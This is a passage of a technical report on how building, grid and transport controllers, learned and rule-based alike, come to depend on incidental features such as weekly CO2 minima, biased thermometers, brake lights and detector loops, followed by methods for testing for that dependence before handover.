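The manufacturers state this condition. Senseair says that the correction will not work in greenhouses or constantly occupied spaces, and advises customers there to turn it off and calibrate the sensor every two to three years. Infineon's sensor needs at least 30 consecutive minutes of fresh air a week. ACHR News' *Sensirion Announces CO₂ sensor* (2026) reports that Sensirion, which also sells self-correcting sensors, acknowledged the problem of permanently occupied spaces when it launched an alternative. But some sensors arrive with the correction switched on, so users who don't read the manual may not know to turn it off. *Environmental Measurement and Control System for Animal Health Research Using Arduino* describes one such sensor, which the researchers used in animal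 chambers after turning the correction off.

The correction is a fixed rule inside the sensor and involves no machine learning, and the resulting error affects a rule-based controller just as badly as a learned one. But the sensor still relies on an incidental feature, because its reading would change if last week's occupancy had been different, even if today's air were the same. A learned controller that uses the reading is therefore working from the same error. The fault is unlikely to show up in the controller's logs, since they contain only the corrected readings.

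### Field measurements of the sensors

Fisk and colleagues checked 208 carbon dioxide sensors in 34 commercial buildings, using either bags of gas at known concentrations or a calibrated instrument placed alongside. Of the 90 sensors tested with gas at 1,010 ppm, 40% were wrong by more than 75 ppm, the limit in California's building standard, and 13% by more than 300 ppm. No facility manager reported calibrating a sensor since its installation. The team took nine of the bad sensors back to the laboratory and found that four barely responded to carbon dioxide, although they had still been in service.

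The self-correcting sensors did much better than the others.

| True level | Average error, self-correcting | Average error, others |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 ppm | 83 ppm | 218 ppm |
| 760 ppm | 73 ppm | 176 ppm |
| 1,010 ppm | 53 ppm | 250 ppm |

Some of this advantage is probably due to the manufacturers, because self-correction no longer predicted accuracy once the team accounted for make and design. Switching the correction off everywhere would still be a mistake, because a building that really does empty at weekends is probably better off with it.

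Two self-correcting sensors from one building may be an example from the field of the hospital-ward failure. They were wrong by about 800 ppm in the building and by about 500 ppm when laboratory testing began. After 11 days in a well-ventilated room, their average error at 1,000 ppm was 50 or 60 ppm. Fisk and colleagues suggest that the air in the building may not have returned regularly to the outdoor level, so the sensors could correct themselves only in the laboratory.

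The direction of the error doesn't fit the simple version of that explanation, because a sensor that had treated stale air as fresh would read too low. The 14 sensors of that make erred almost entirely by reading too high, with an average error of +269 ppm and an average absolute error of 271 ppm. Perhaps this model follows a more complicated rule than taking the lowest reading. Fisk and colleagues also mention a possible fault in the building's signal processing, which could explain some of the 800 but not the 500 in the laboratory.

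Errors also persist in buildings that people watch closely. Serrano Lapuente, Herrada and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Assessment of a Set of CO2 Concentration Sensors*, analysed 14 years of readings from a Spanish office building and found offsets of 2 to 301 ppm. To compare the sensors with a better one, they needed days when the building was certainly empty, so they normally used the August holidays and, in 2020, the lockdown. The automatic correction also relies on empty periods, but here somebody checked that the building was empty.

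An offset matters less if the controller uses only changes in a sensor's own readings, for example to detect when people arrive and leave. It also cancels out of the difference between indoor and outdoor readings if one sensor takes both. Fisk and colleagues tested a system of this kind that read about 110 ppm too high everywhere, but the indoor-outdoor difference it measured was nearly right.

Newer sensors seem to be better, at least when new or recently checked. *Low-Cost CO2 Sensors*, a 2026 study, tested 23 cheap sensors side by side in conditions typical of Irish schools. Their typical error was 18 ppm before any correction, and fewer than 1% of readings fell outside the manufacturers' stated accuracy. These results are weak evidence of how sensors perform over years of unattended service, for which there is still no common test. In April 2026, Soriano presented a plan in *Assessment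 of CO2 sensors for ventilation control* to test six models before and after a year of use, but some details, such as the dirtying of the sensors, were still undecided. Five of the six correct themselves from a baseline, and the cheapest of these costs €11. The sixth uses a second wavelength of light and is the most expensive, at €86.

### Where the sensor hangs

Even an accurate sensor measures only the air around it. Fisk and colleagues compared carbon dioxide levels at several points on the walls of six meeting rooms. Average levels over a meeting differed by 43 to 242 ppm between the highest and lowest points in the same room. Exhaled breath contains around 50,000 ppm, so people sitting next to a sensor can raise its reading. During one crowded seminar, the lowest readings came from the wall below the projection screen, where few people were sitting.

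A controller tuned to a sensor on that wall would also depend on the seating plan. Turning the chairs to face the other way would raise the reading even with the same number of people in the room. Fisk and colleagues tentatively prefer to measure at the grilles where air leaves the room. In rooms with two such grilles, the average readings at the two agreed within 6 ppm, but they could differ from the average along the walls by as much as 16%.

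The data can also come from the wrong room. In one building, the readings in the building management system differed from those on two sensors' own displays by an average of 290 ppm, and for at least one of these sensors the system was showing data from a different sensor. A model can fit mislabelled readings quite well if the two rooms fill and empty together, but it will fail when only one of them is in use.

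In a hypothetical example, the reading from a thermostat that hangs in the afternoon sun would depend on the weather and the position of the blinds as well as the room's temperature. Counting people directly would avoid the need to estimate occupancy from carbon dioxide, and the California Energy Commission (2021) has tested people counters as well as gas sensors for controlling ventilation. But a counter over a door has to infer how many people are in the room from how many crossed the threshold, so one missed departure can leave the count too high until someone resets it.

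### A one-degree error under conventional rules

Bad readings also make rule-based controllers perform worse. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated how much a thermometer error changes the savings from ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a published set of standard control rules. The rule they tested gradually raises the temperature of the air supplied to the rooms until too many rooms become uncomfortable, then lowers it again. This saves energy by reducing how much the system cools air that it then has to reheat.

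Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Deployment in the Performance of ASHRAE Guideline 36*, simulated a year of Knoxville weather with a model they calibrated against a real test building. In some runs every room thermometer was exact, and in others every one read 1 °C too high or 1 °C too low. They also varied how well the equipment in each room held its temperature. Compared with a fixed supply temperature of 12.8 °C, the Guideline 36 rule saved between 14% and 36% of annual energy. Huang and colleagues attribute a 2.5-fold change in savings to the one-degree error.

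The thermometers that read too high produced the larger savings because they led the controller to keep the rooms colder than intended. This building mostly needs heating, so the reheating coils used less energy. Since the comparison case had exact thermometers, part of the "saving" came from colder rooms. A learned controller scored on energy use and measured comfort would be rewarded for the same error, and the logged temperatures would look fine.

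The effect on peak power ranged from a 25% reduction to a 75% increase. Huang and colleagues advise reading these figures only qualitatively, because one-minute simulation steps are too coarse to capture how the equipment switches on and off. They also simulated only one climate and an unoccupied building with an oversized air system. In a crowded office in a hot place, a thermometer that reads high would probably raise the energy bill, because the extra cooling would cost more than the reheating it saves.

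### Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

Electricity forecasters have long used the calendar to predict demand, because demand on a Tuesday resembles demand on earlier Tuesdays, when the same offices and schools were open. The day of the week is a proxy for whether people go to work. In March 2020 much of the United States stopped going to work, and that proxy became less reliable.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported that weekday demand was beginning to look like weekend demand at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) makes the same comparison for New York after the state's stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020. A forecaster who noticed this could have entered every day into the model as a Saturday, which would have matched people's behaviour more closely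 than the correct day did.

The forecasts got worse but did not fail completely. *Reaching new lows* cites an estimate by Brewer (2020) that the average error of the day-ahead forecast at PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, jumped to 3%. In southern California, the grid operator's forecasts of peak demand missed by an average of 6.48% between 16 and 27 March, according to Enverus' *What Machine Learning Helps Us Know About Power Demand Destruction During COVID-19* (2020). Enverus, which sells forecasts, put its own error at 5.83%, so its machine learning was only slightly more accurate during those two weeks. Compared with hours of similar temperature before the pandemic, the drop in demand there grew from 5–7% to 10–13% within five days, so fast that even a model retrained every night would have lagged behind.

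These figures describe a past and unusually sharp break. The trouble was also shorter in some places than one might expect. In New England, summer demand up to 11 July 2020 was consistent with that year's forecast, according to RTO Insider's *ISO-NE* (2020). Home air conditioning may have made up for the empty offices, in which case the forecast total was right partly for the wrong reasons.

One early response was to add new inputs. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* combined demand and weather data with counts of COVID cases. Case counts were a sensible proxy for people staying at home in the spring of 2020, but they would be a poor one now, because infections no longer close offices. Forecasters have since put more work into adaptive models, which adjust their weights as each day's demand comes in. These models recover faster when a routine changes, but they also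 adapt to the errors of a faulty meter. Anyone retraining an older model has to decide how to handle the records from 2020, when demand on a given weekday followed a different pattern.

Water networks have a close relative of the carbon dioxide sensor's weekly minimum. Utilities commonly estimate leakage from the flow into a district in the small hours, when customers use little water. If a laundry in the district starts a night shift, the estimate rises although no pipe has burst, and a learned controller that lowers the pressure to limit leaks might then do so for no reason. (This too is an illustration.)

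### An inventory for one site

The list of declared inputs is the place to start, but it may not include the seating plan or the night shift, both of which can affect the readings. It also helps to walk round the site with someone who works there and ask what has stayed the same for as long as the logs go back. Cleaners, for example, may know more about when the building is empty than the engineer who configured the schedule.

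In the table below, the rows on the day of the week, sensor position and sensor labels draw on field measurements. The row on the lowest weekly reading combines manufacturers' documents with arithmetic, and the row on thermometer error is based on a simulation. The other rows follow from how the equipment works. A site may well have links that are not listed.

| Feature | What it stands in for | What is likely to end the link | Who would know |
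|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | People in the building; equipment running | New shifts, working from home, the change to summer time | Tenant's office manager |
| Day of the week | Whether offices and schools are open | Public holidays, strikes, a lockdown | Tenants, school administrators |
| Lowest carbon dioxide reading of the week | Outdoor air | Round-the-clock use; a closed-up new building with bare concrete | Night security staff, cleaners |
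| Carbon dioxide level | Fresh air per person | A device that removes the gas; more active or younger occupants | Whoever buys air cleaners or books the rooms |
| Carbon dioxide at one point on a wall | The average in the room | New furniture or seating | People who use the room |
| Thermometer with a constant error | True room temperature | Recalibration or replacement | Controls technician |
| Thermometer in a shared space | Temperature in the rest of that space | A new partition | Fit-out contractor |
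| Pipe size | Heat delivered to each room | A stuck or readjusted valve | Heating engineer |
| Sensor's label in the building management system | The room of that name | Rewiring, renumbered rooms, a software migration | Building management system contractor |
| Second chiller running | High cooling load | New start-up rules, a chiller out for repair | Plant operator |
| Last month's electricity use | Next month's | A tenant moving in or out, new machinery | Letting agent, tenant's engineer |
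| Water flow in the small hours | Leakage | A customer's night shift, garden watering | Utility's account manager for large customers |

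## Road markings, signals and vehicle lights in transport

Engineers chose the readings that the chiller-plant controller received, but a car's camera records everything in front of it, including shadows, old paint and sometimes the car's own dashboard. Nobody lists which parts of the image the model may use. The road also belongs to someone else, so a highway agency can repaint a line, or a contractor can dig through a cable, without knowing that a controller depends on it.

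### The brake light on the dashboard

Many driving models learn from recordings of human drivers to steer and brake as the drivers did when given the same camera images. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which the images show both a pedestrian in the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model controls the car, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the model never starts braking. A second model, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, has to use the pedestrian instead, and drives well.

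De Haan and colleagues used the brake-light car as an illustration and did not build one. An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour the light. Suppose the recordings contain ten images a second and the driver brakes 100 times in an hour. A model that copies the light will be wrong once each time the driver presses the pedal and once each time the driver releases it, which makes 200 errors in 36,000 images. It would agree with the driver 99.4% of the time, but it would never brake when driving on its own.

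In this form of shortcut learning, now usually called causal confusion, the model mistakes an effect of the driver's action for its cause. Unlike the subway clock, the brake light stops being useful as soon as the model takes over from the human, even if nothing on the road has changed.

De Haan and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. They used two standard control tasks (a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, and a hopping robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without a record of the previous action, which in the games was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-back demonstrations. When the networks controlled the tasks, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never matched them.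 In Pong, the network that could use the number predicted the held-back demonstrations better than the network without it, but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other model. It also had about twice as many collisions, though this difference is less certain because the collision counts varied so much.

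Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. Each of the n inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network with random sets of inputs blanked out, so that it could act on any of the 2ⁿ sets. They then let the network act on some of the sets and recorded its scores, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the sets led to the most different actions. Testing every set would take far too long, so they assumed that each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount and estimated those amounts by linear regression.

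In the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. For the games, De Haan and colleagues first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with a separate number for each thing in the scene. In two of the three games, trial runs then raised scores to the level of networks that were not given the misleading number, but asking the expert did not help. They acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in simple synthetic settings. On a real road, a trial run of a candidate that ignores pedestrians would be dangerous, so the method would need a good simulator or a closed track.

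A more recent remedy trains a model to concentrate on the parts of the image that human drivers look at. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze during 71 minutes of simulated driving. The method's improvement over plain imitation was 76% larger than the next best method's. It assumes that drivers don't look at irrelevant things, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit is not always true. It would presumably also do little about a misleading input that isn't in the image, such as the car's speed.

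### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, and notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or an expensive procedure in which an expert keeps correcting the model. One of the best-known cases is the inertia problem, in which a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that researchers have also found that models can get competitive scores on driving benchmarks using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions.

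Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, gave false speeds to VAD, an existing planning model, on recordings of real driving. When they set the speed to zero and left the images unchanged, the average error in its planned path rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. They also designed a model that keeps the car's speed out of one of its two parallel branches, so that branch must plan from the scene. This model's error rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres. Both errors grew about ninefold, although the paper describes the new model as much more resilient and its error was smaller in metres.

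How much of this is a fault is unclear. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 40 metres in three seconds, so any sensible plan depends on speed. A model that receives a false speed can therefore be expected to plan badly. Testing whether the model neglects the road requires changing the road while keeping the speed the same.

Retraining a model without an input tests how well it can learn to do without that input. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a driving model trained with the car's own motion as an input scored 86.8 on a benchmark, and one trained without it scored 0.6 points lower. But a model that had the input during training may still depend on it heavily.

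Removing the camera input tests more directly whether a trained model uses what is in front of the car. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed it from Impromptu-VLA, a model that plans from a front-facing camera and a text description of the car's recent motion. On recorded drives, the average error in its planned path rose by only 7%, from 31 to 33 centimetres. In a simulator where the model's own actions determined what happened next, its safety score fell by 15%. Even that fall may understate the problem, because the model already collided in 77% of these deliberately dangerous runs with the camera working, compared with 79% without it.

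Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test so far in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, using pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the car's lane. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58% of the planned paths ran into it.

The model had detected the obstacle, since a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from its internal representation of the images whether one was there. Yet the planned speed depended mostly on the car's recent speed. On recordings of unusual real situations, such as road works and dense crowds, removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The model's written reasoning also had little influence on the plan. When Cercola and colleagues turned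 a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

They then let the model drive in a simulator built from real recordings, where a car ahead came to a stop. In 24 scenes the model had to brake to avoid the car. It slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal driving, and hit the car in 13 of the 24 scenes. When they supplied the car's exact position and steered the planning process away from it, without retraining, the collisions fell to zero, so the model was able to plan a stop. A version that estimated the position from the model's own representation worked well in the first simulator, but its detector failed when they moved it unchanged to the second.

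Ordinary tests can easily miss this fault, because human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of these approaches in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. In real recordings with a stationary object ahead, typically a car parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of the model's plans touched the object. All the hazards in the study were simulated, so the collision figures do not estimate how often such a car would crash on real roads.

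### Lane keeping on repaired roads

Lane-keeping systems find the painted lines in a camera image and steer the car between them. The paint is an intended input, but roadworks leave other lines. Crews fill cracks with dark sealant that can run along the lane for many metres, and when they move a lane, the old paint may still show. If a system follows one of these lines, its steering depends on an incidental feature that does not mark the current lane.

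Carmakers know about this problem. Honda's manual, under *Lane Departure Warning*, lists multiple or varied markings left by road repairs among the conditions in which the system may not work properly, and Lexus warns of repair marks in the asphalt. Neither warning indicates how often the problem occurs.

*OpenLKA* (2025), a collection of data from production cars, records the same kind of error at a place where two roads joined and the camera picked the wrong line. The system's confidence in both lines stayed steady, but the apparent width of the lane suddenly changed, and the car veered right as it tried to centre itself. At another site, where a line split in two, the detection probability fell below 0.2 and the car also veered. The first case is more worrying for anyone monitoring such a system, because a confidence reading would have given no warning. An old line beside a new one could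 plausibly have the same effect.

More of the measurements concern paint that is hard to see. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) reports two serious lane deviations on a pale road with white markings. The Government of Western Australia's *Automated Driving Lane departure Warning LDW project report 1* (2021) describes a road test in which drivers deliberately drifted out of their lane 189 times. The car warned them correctly 81% of the time overall, with rates of 95% at marked centrelines, 90% at marked edges and 39% at unmarked edges.

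The system evidently detected some edges without paint. Austroads' *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision* (2020) explains that automated steering also uses roadside features such as kerbs and shoulders. Rebuilding a shoulder could therefore affect a car's steering even if the paint does not change.

Drivers can't count on the dashboard to show when the system is having difficulty with road markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of production cars, found that the system's internal confidence was low in 8% of seconds on clear markings, 13% on faded ones and 18% on low-contrast ones. Neither increase over clear markings was statistically significant once the study accounted for other driving conditions. The dashboard status did not consistently follow the state of the markings, and its behaviour varied by make. In Hondas, for example, it showed that the lines could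 not be detected in 9% of seconds on faded markings, against 5% on clear ones.

A Nordic project sought a basis for minimum road-marking standards for machine detection, but concluded after its pilot stage that minimum values were probably impossible to find because the relationships were too complex, according to NMFV's *AVRM Nordisk vejmarkering konference 25. januar 2023* (2023). It may be more practical to survey the markings with a car's lane-keeping system. In *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data*, researchers drove more than 5,000 miles of interstate in Indiana and recorded where such a system detected the lines. The share of lanes with both lines detected rose from 80.2% in 2020 to 92.3% in 2021. Such a survey helps an agency decide where to repaint, but a high detection rate does not guarantee that the system has found the right lines.

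### Traffic signals that lose their detectors

Many traffic signals count vehicles with inductive loops, coils of wire buried in the road surface. Crews that dig up or resurface the road can cut these loops. If the controller then receives a count of zero, it cannot directly distinguish a broken loop from an empty road.

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated this at a single junction, using traffic levels from a real one. Their controller learned by trial and error. Every ten seconds it chose which of four phases, or groups of traffic movements, should have a green light, based on the longest queue in each phase and the time since that phase was last green. In the failures shown below, all the queue data for a phase read zero.

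| Controller and condition | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| Learned, all detectors working | 202 s |
| Learned, one phase reads zero for two hours | 241 s |
| Learned, long random failures in any phase | 437 s |
| The same failures, with dropout in training | 281 s |
| Conventional, responding to working detectors | 300 s |
| Fixed timings | 341 s |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. When detector failures were long and affected several phases, the learned controller trained with dropout still beat a conventional controller whose detectors were all working, but without dropout it did worse than fixed timings, which need no detectors.

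The second row is the closest to a loop cut by road works, and a rise from 202 to 241 seconds seems tolerable. But the learned controllers in the failure rows had been trained with such failures. Rodrigues and Azevedo also tested a controller that had not, and it became very unreliable, with extremely poor travel times in some runs. A city that installs a controller trained only on working detectors should expect results closer to these.

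The designers deliberately gave the controller a kind of clock, the time since a phase's last green light. This input helps because it doesn't depend on a detector that a road crew could cut. If a phase's detector reads zero for long enough, the controller can still learn to give that phase a turn.

The failure poses a further risk if the controller keeps learning in service, because in this design its score also depends on queue lengths. If it calculates the score from the same failed detector, it could learn that leaving the affected drivers at a red light does not worsen its score.

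Another approach is to estimate traffic conditions where data is missing. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, did this for road networks in which some junctions had no sensors, and report consistent performance at different rates of missing data. All of this evidence comes from simulation. Road works are probably a harder case than a junction that never had a sensor, because they also divert traffic, so an estimate based on the usual flow may be wrong just when the controller relies on it.

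### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. This field case is well documented, but it is less clear whether the taxis relied on an incidental feature.

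The signals themselves were an intended input, and Waymo had planned for losing them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. During the outage that Saturday, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

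The confirmation system may have depended on outages being small and rare. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. (The numbers are invented.) At 8 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 12, the backlog grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes. In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ and staff answer them at a lower rate μ, a car that asks after time t will wait

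(λ/μ − 1) × t.

At 30 requests a minute, a request made after an hour would wait two hours. A system like this can work perfectly for years and then fail within an hour, with no change in how each car handles a junction.

Under the earlier definition, the state that matters is the junction in front of the car, and the incidental feature is the number of other cars requesting help at the same time. If that number determines whether the car moves off in ten seconds or blocks the road for ten minutes, the whole service relies on it. This could happen even if the driving model had learned nothing wrong, because the reliance would be in the procedure around the model. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this reliance.

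Waymo's statement is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. The company says it set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment, that they were "effective during smaller outages", and that it is now refining them to match its current scale. It doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many people were answering them, how long the cars waited or how large an outage the designers had in mind. The designers may have overlooked the possibility of a citywide power cut, or considered it and accepted the risk. The published accounts also don't establish how many of the stalled cars were waiting for an answer and how many were stuck in traffic. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals.

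Robotaxis also blocked each other, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests to remote staff, but the cars will then depend on the outage information being correct and up to date.

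## Testing for hidden reliance before handover

A commissioning team can start looking for reliance as soon as it has the model and the logged data, before the controller moves any equipment. It makes sense to start with inexpensive desk tests and finish with live ones, because each test can miss a reliance that a later one may catch. The team can choose which features to test from an inventory of the site's timetables, sensors and habits.

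### Splitting the logged data

Developers normally hold back part of the log and test the model on it. If they pick the held-back records at random, the test reveals very little about reliance. In a log with one entry every five minutes, a random split may put 10:05 in the training data and 10:10 in the test data. Both entries were recorded in the same weather, with the same people in the building and the same faulty thermometer. A better test holds back a whole season, building or operating regime, such as the cold weeks when some plants cool their water without running the chillers' compressors. Splitting the log at the date of a known sensor recalibration is another good option.

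In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) prepared a learned controller for the cooled ceiling of an occupied office in a Swiss research building. They fitted four thermal models to two weeks of field data from July and August 2022, then tested them on a separate week in late August.

| Parts of the office in the model | Typical error, fitted period | Typical error, later week |
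|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.42 °C | 0.72 °C |
| Room and outer wall | 0.35 °C | 0.66 °C |
| Room and cooled ceiling | 0.33 °C | 0.59 °C |
| Room, outer wall and cooled ceiling | 0.30 °C | 0.62 °C |

All four errors rose by at least 70%. The most detailed model fitted best but did slightly worse than a simpler one in the later week, so the team chose the simpler model.

This split could not have revealed a reliance on office hours, because both periods came from the same summer and used the same controller. All four models missed sharp temperature peaks in the late afternoon, which Silvestri and colleagues attributed to unmeasured heat from sources such as appliances and lights. A more flexible model might have fitted those peaks by using the time of day, and would probably have passed the August test too.

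Reporting errors separately for each kind of day also helps. In the earlier platform example, where a controller estimates a crowd from the clock and a noisy sensor, suppose that 1% of the logged moments come from concerts. The fitted model's typical error is 31 people over a random held-back sample, which looks tolerable, but about 220 for the concert moments alone.

A split can only use differences that the log contains. The office records that Goldfeder and Sipple published would let a developer hold back an entire building. But no split of those records can show how well a model predicts the effects of actions the existing control policy never took. Testing that requires deliberately changing the inputs.

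### Intervention tests on the model

An intervention test changes one input, holds the others fixed and records the response. At this stage the tester edits only the numbers that go into the model, so the site itself doesn't have to change. In the platform example, the model gives the clock-based guess a weight of 0.9 and the sensor a weight of 0.1. Its designers installed the sensor to count people, so they would presumably expect the sensor to have the larger weight.

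| Change to the inputs | What the designers would expect | What the estimate does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor up by 300 people, clock guess fixed | Rises by nearly 300 | Rises by 30 |
| Clock guess up by 300 people, sensor fixed | Hardly moves | Rises by 270 |
| Both up by 300 people | Rises by 300 | Rises by 300 |

On an ordinary day the two inputs rise and fall together, as in the last row, and the model looks fine.

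Freezing a sensor is another useful edit. If the sensor sticks at 100 while the clock guess climbs from 100 to 400, the estimate climbs to 370. This reliance on the clock would be a problem on the night of the concert, when the clock guess is wrong, though an operator might welcome it on other nights because it lets the controller cope with a broken sensor.

If the system uses a camera, the tester can mask part of the image, such as the clock on the wall, and see whether the output changes. But the output may change just because a black rectangle is unfamiliar. The tester can mask a patch of the same size elsewhere for comparison or, better, paste in a clock that shows a different time. Cercola and colleagues avoided the problem by using paired driving scenes.

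The tester should repeat each change from many starting points, because a controller with a threshold may respond to a false cue only when it is close to that threshold. Computing time is no obstacle, since trying five values of each of 50 inputs from 100 starting points takes 25,000 runs of the model, about a quarter as many as the chiller-plant controller did every five minutes.

Hidden reliance is harder to detect when several inputs carry the same cue, because shifting the clock alone may not change the system's behavior. Testers can instead replay a real day's readings, moving everything that follows the timetable by three hours and keeping the readings that depend on people at their original times.

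### The model tests at the chiller plants

Luo and colleagues needed tests of this kind because their model of the chiller plants had predicted energy use accurately while ignoring its own actions. They first wrote down how the plant should respond. Engineers knew, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. To see how much, the team compared one chiller with two, using logged data from a narrow range of outdoor conditions. Two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships, each supported by engineering knowledge and the data.

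Each relationship then became a set of small tests. Each test changed a single action at one logged moment and compared the model's predicted response with the expected one. For example, one test raised and lowered the chillers' setpoint of 42 °F (5.6 °C) by half a degree Fahrenheit to see how the predicted energy use changed.

The team generated so many tests that nobody could check them all by eye, so they combined the results into one score:

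score = average over relationships of (average over logged moments of |predicted change − expected change| / norm).

A lower score is better. The norm puts different quantities on a common scale, so an error in flow rate can count alongside an error in temperature. For most relationships, the norm was the standard deviation of the expected trend, but the team chose a constant by hand for energy use, which varies mainly with the weather.

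In the invented pump example from earlier, three quite different models fit the log perfectly, which shows why such a score is more useful than prediction error. Switching one pump off in the test should reduce power by 30 kW, and the norm is 30.

| Effect of one pump in the model | Error on the log | Predicted change with one pump off | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 30 kW (correct) | 0 | −30 kW | 0 |
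| No effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Saves 20 kW | 0 | +20 kW | 1.67 |

The combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model, even if its ordinary prediction error was worse.

A low average error can still hide a serious fault. Suppose there are 30 relationships and each norm equals the expected response. A model that gets 29 exactly right but ignores the pumps completely scores 0.03. A model that is 5% off on everything scores 0.05, which looks worse, though it is much safer to install. Limiting the error on each relationship, as well as the average, would prevent this.

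These tests also covered only relationships that the engineers already knew about. They checked that the model responded to relevant inputs, but a test for reliance has to check for responses to irrelevant ones. The same method can do this if someone adds tests with an expected response of zero, such as changing the clock while the load stays the same. The standard deviation of a flat trend is zero, so someone has to choose a tolerance as the norm for these tests, for example a quarter of a degree on a setpoint.

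### Permutation importance and attribution maps

Many software packages can rank a model's inputs by importance. A common method is permutation importance, which *Predictability of Machine Learning Algorithms and Related Feature Extraction Techniques* (2023) defines as the increase in a model's prediction error from shuffling one input's values among the records. If the model does not use the input, shuffling it does not change the error.

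Suppose the number of people on the platform has a standard deviation of 100. Shuffling the clock guess raises the model's typical error from 19 people to 129, while shuffling the sensor raises it from 19 to 24. The test correctly ranks the clock above the sensor and shows that the model depends heavily on the clock. The increase in squared error is 81 times larger for the clock than for the sensor, which is the square of the ratio between their weights. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows more generally that in a linear model with standardised inputs, each input's permutation importance is the square of its coefficient.

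The ranking becomes unreliable when inputs are correlated. If the log contains two copies of the clock guess and the model divides the weight equally between them, shuffling one copy raises the error only to 65. With ten copies, shuffling one raises it only to 22, so each copy appears less important than the sensor, although together they still have nine times its weight. A building could plausibly have ten such inputs, because the lifts, the lights, the boiler and the ventilation may all follow the same timetable. Shuffling the whole group together restores the original figure of 129, but the tester needs to know which inputs belong to the group.

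Correlation between inputs can also inflate their importance scores. Shuffling creates combinations that never occurred, such as a 3 am clock reading with a 6 pm crowd. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* illustrates this with two inputs that rise together. The real records lie along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled ones fill the whole square, so the test mostly scores the model on combinations unlike its training data. Flexible models such as random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks have to extrapolate to these combinations, and their errors make correlated inputs look more important than they are.

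Researchers have tried to fix this by shuffling an input only among records that are otherwise similar. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a review, this changes what the score means and in the worst case can break the method. It is also a poor way to find hidden reliance. If the clock and the crowd always move together in the log, records with similar crowds have similar clock readings, so shuffling hardly changes the readings and the clock's score is close to zero even if the system relies on the clock.

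The unfamiliar combinations of inputs that a shuffle creates are less of a defect for this purpose than the statistical literature suggests. A crowded platform at a normally quiet hour never appeared in the log, but it happens on the night of a concert, and the owner needs to know what the controller would do. Other combinations are physically impossible, such as a high flow of water with every pump off, and a strange output there is no cause for concern. A shuffle mixes both kinds, while a person designing an intervention test can choose the ones that could happen.

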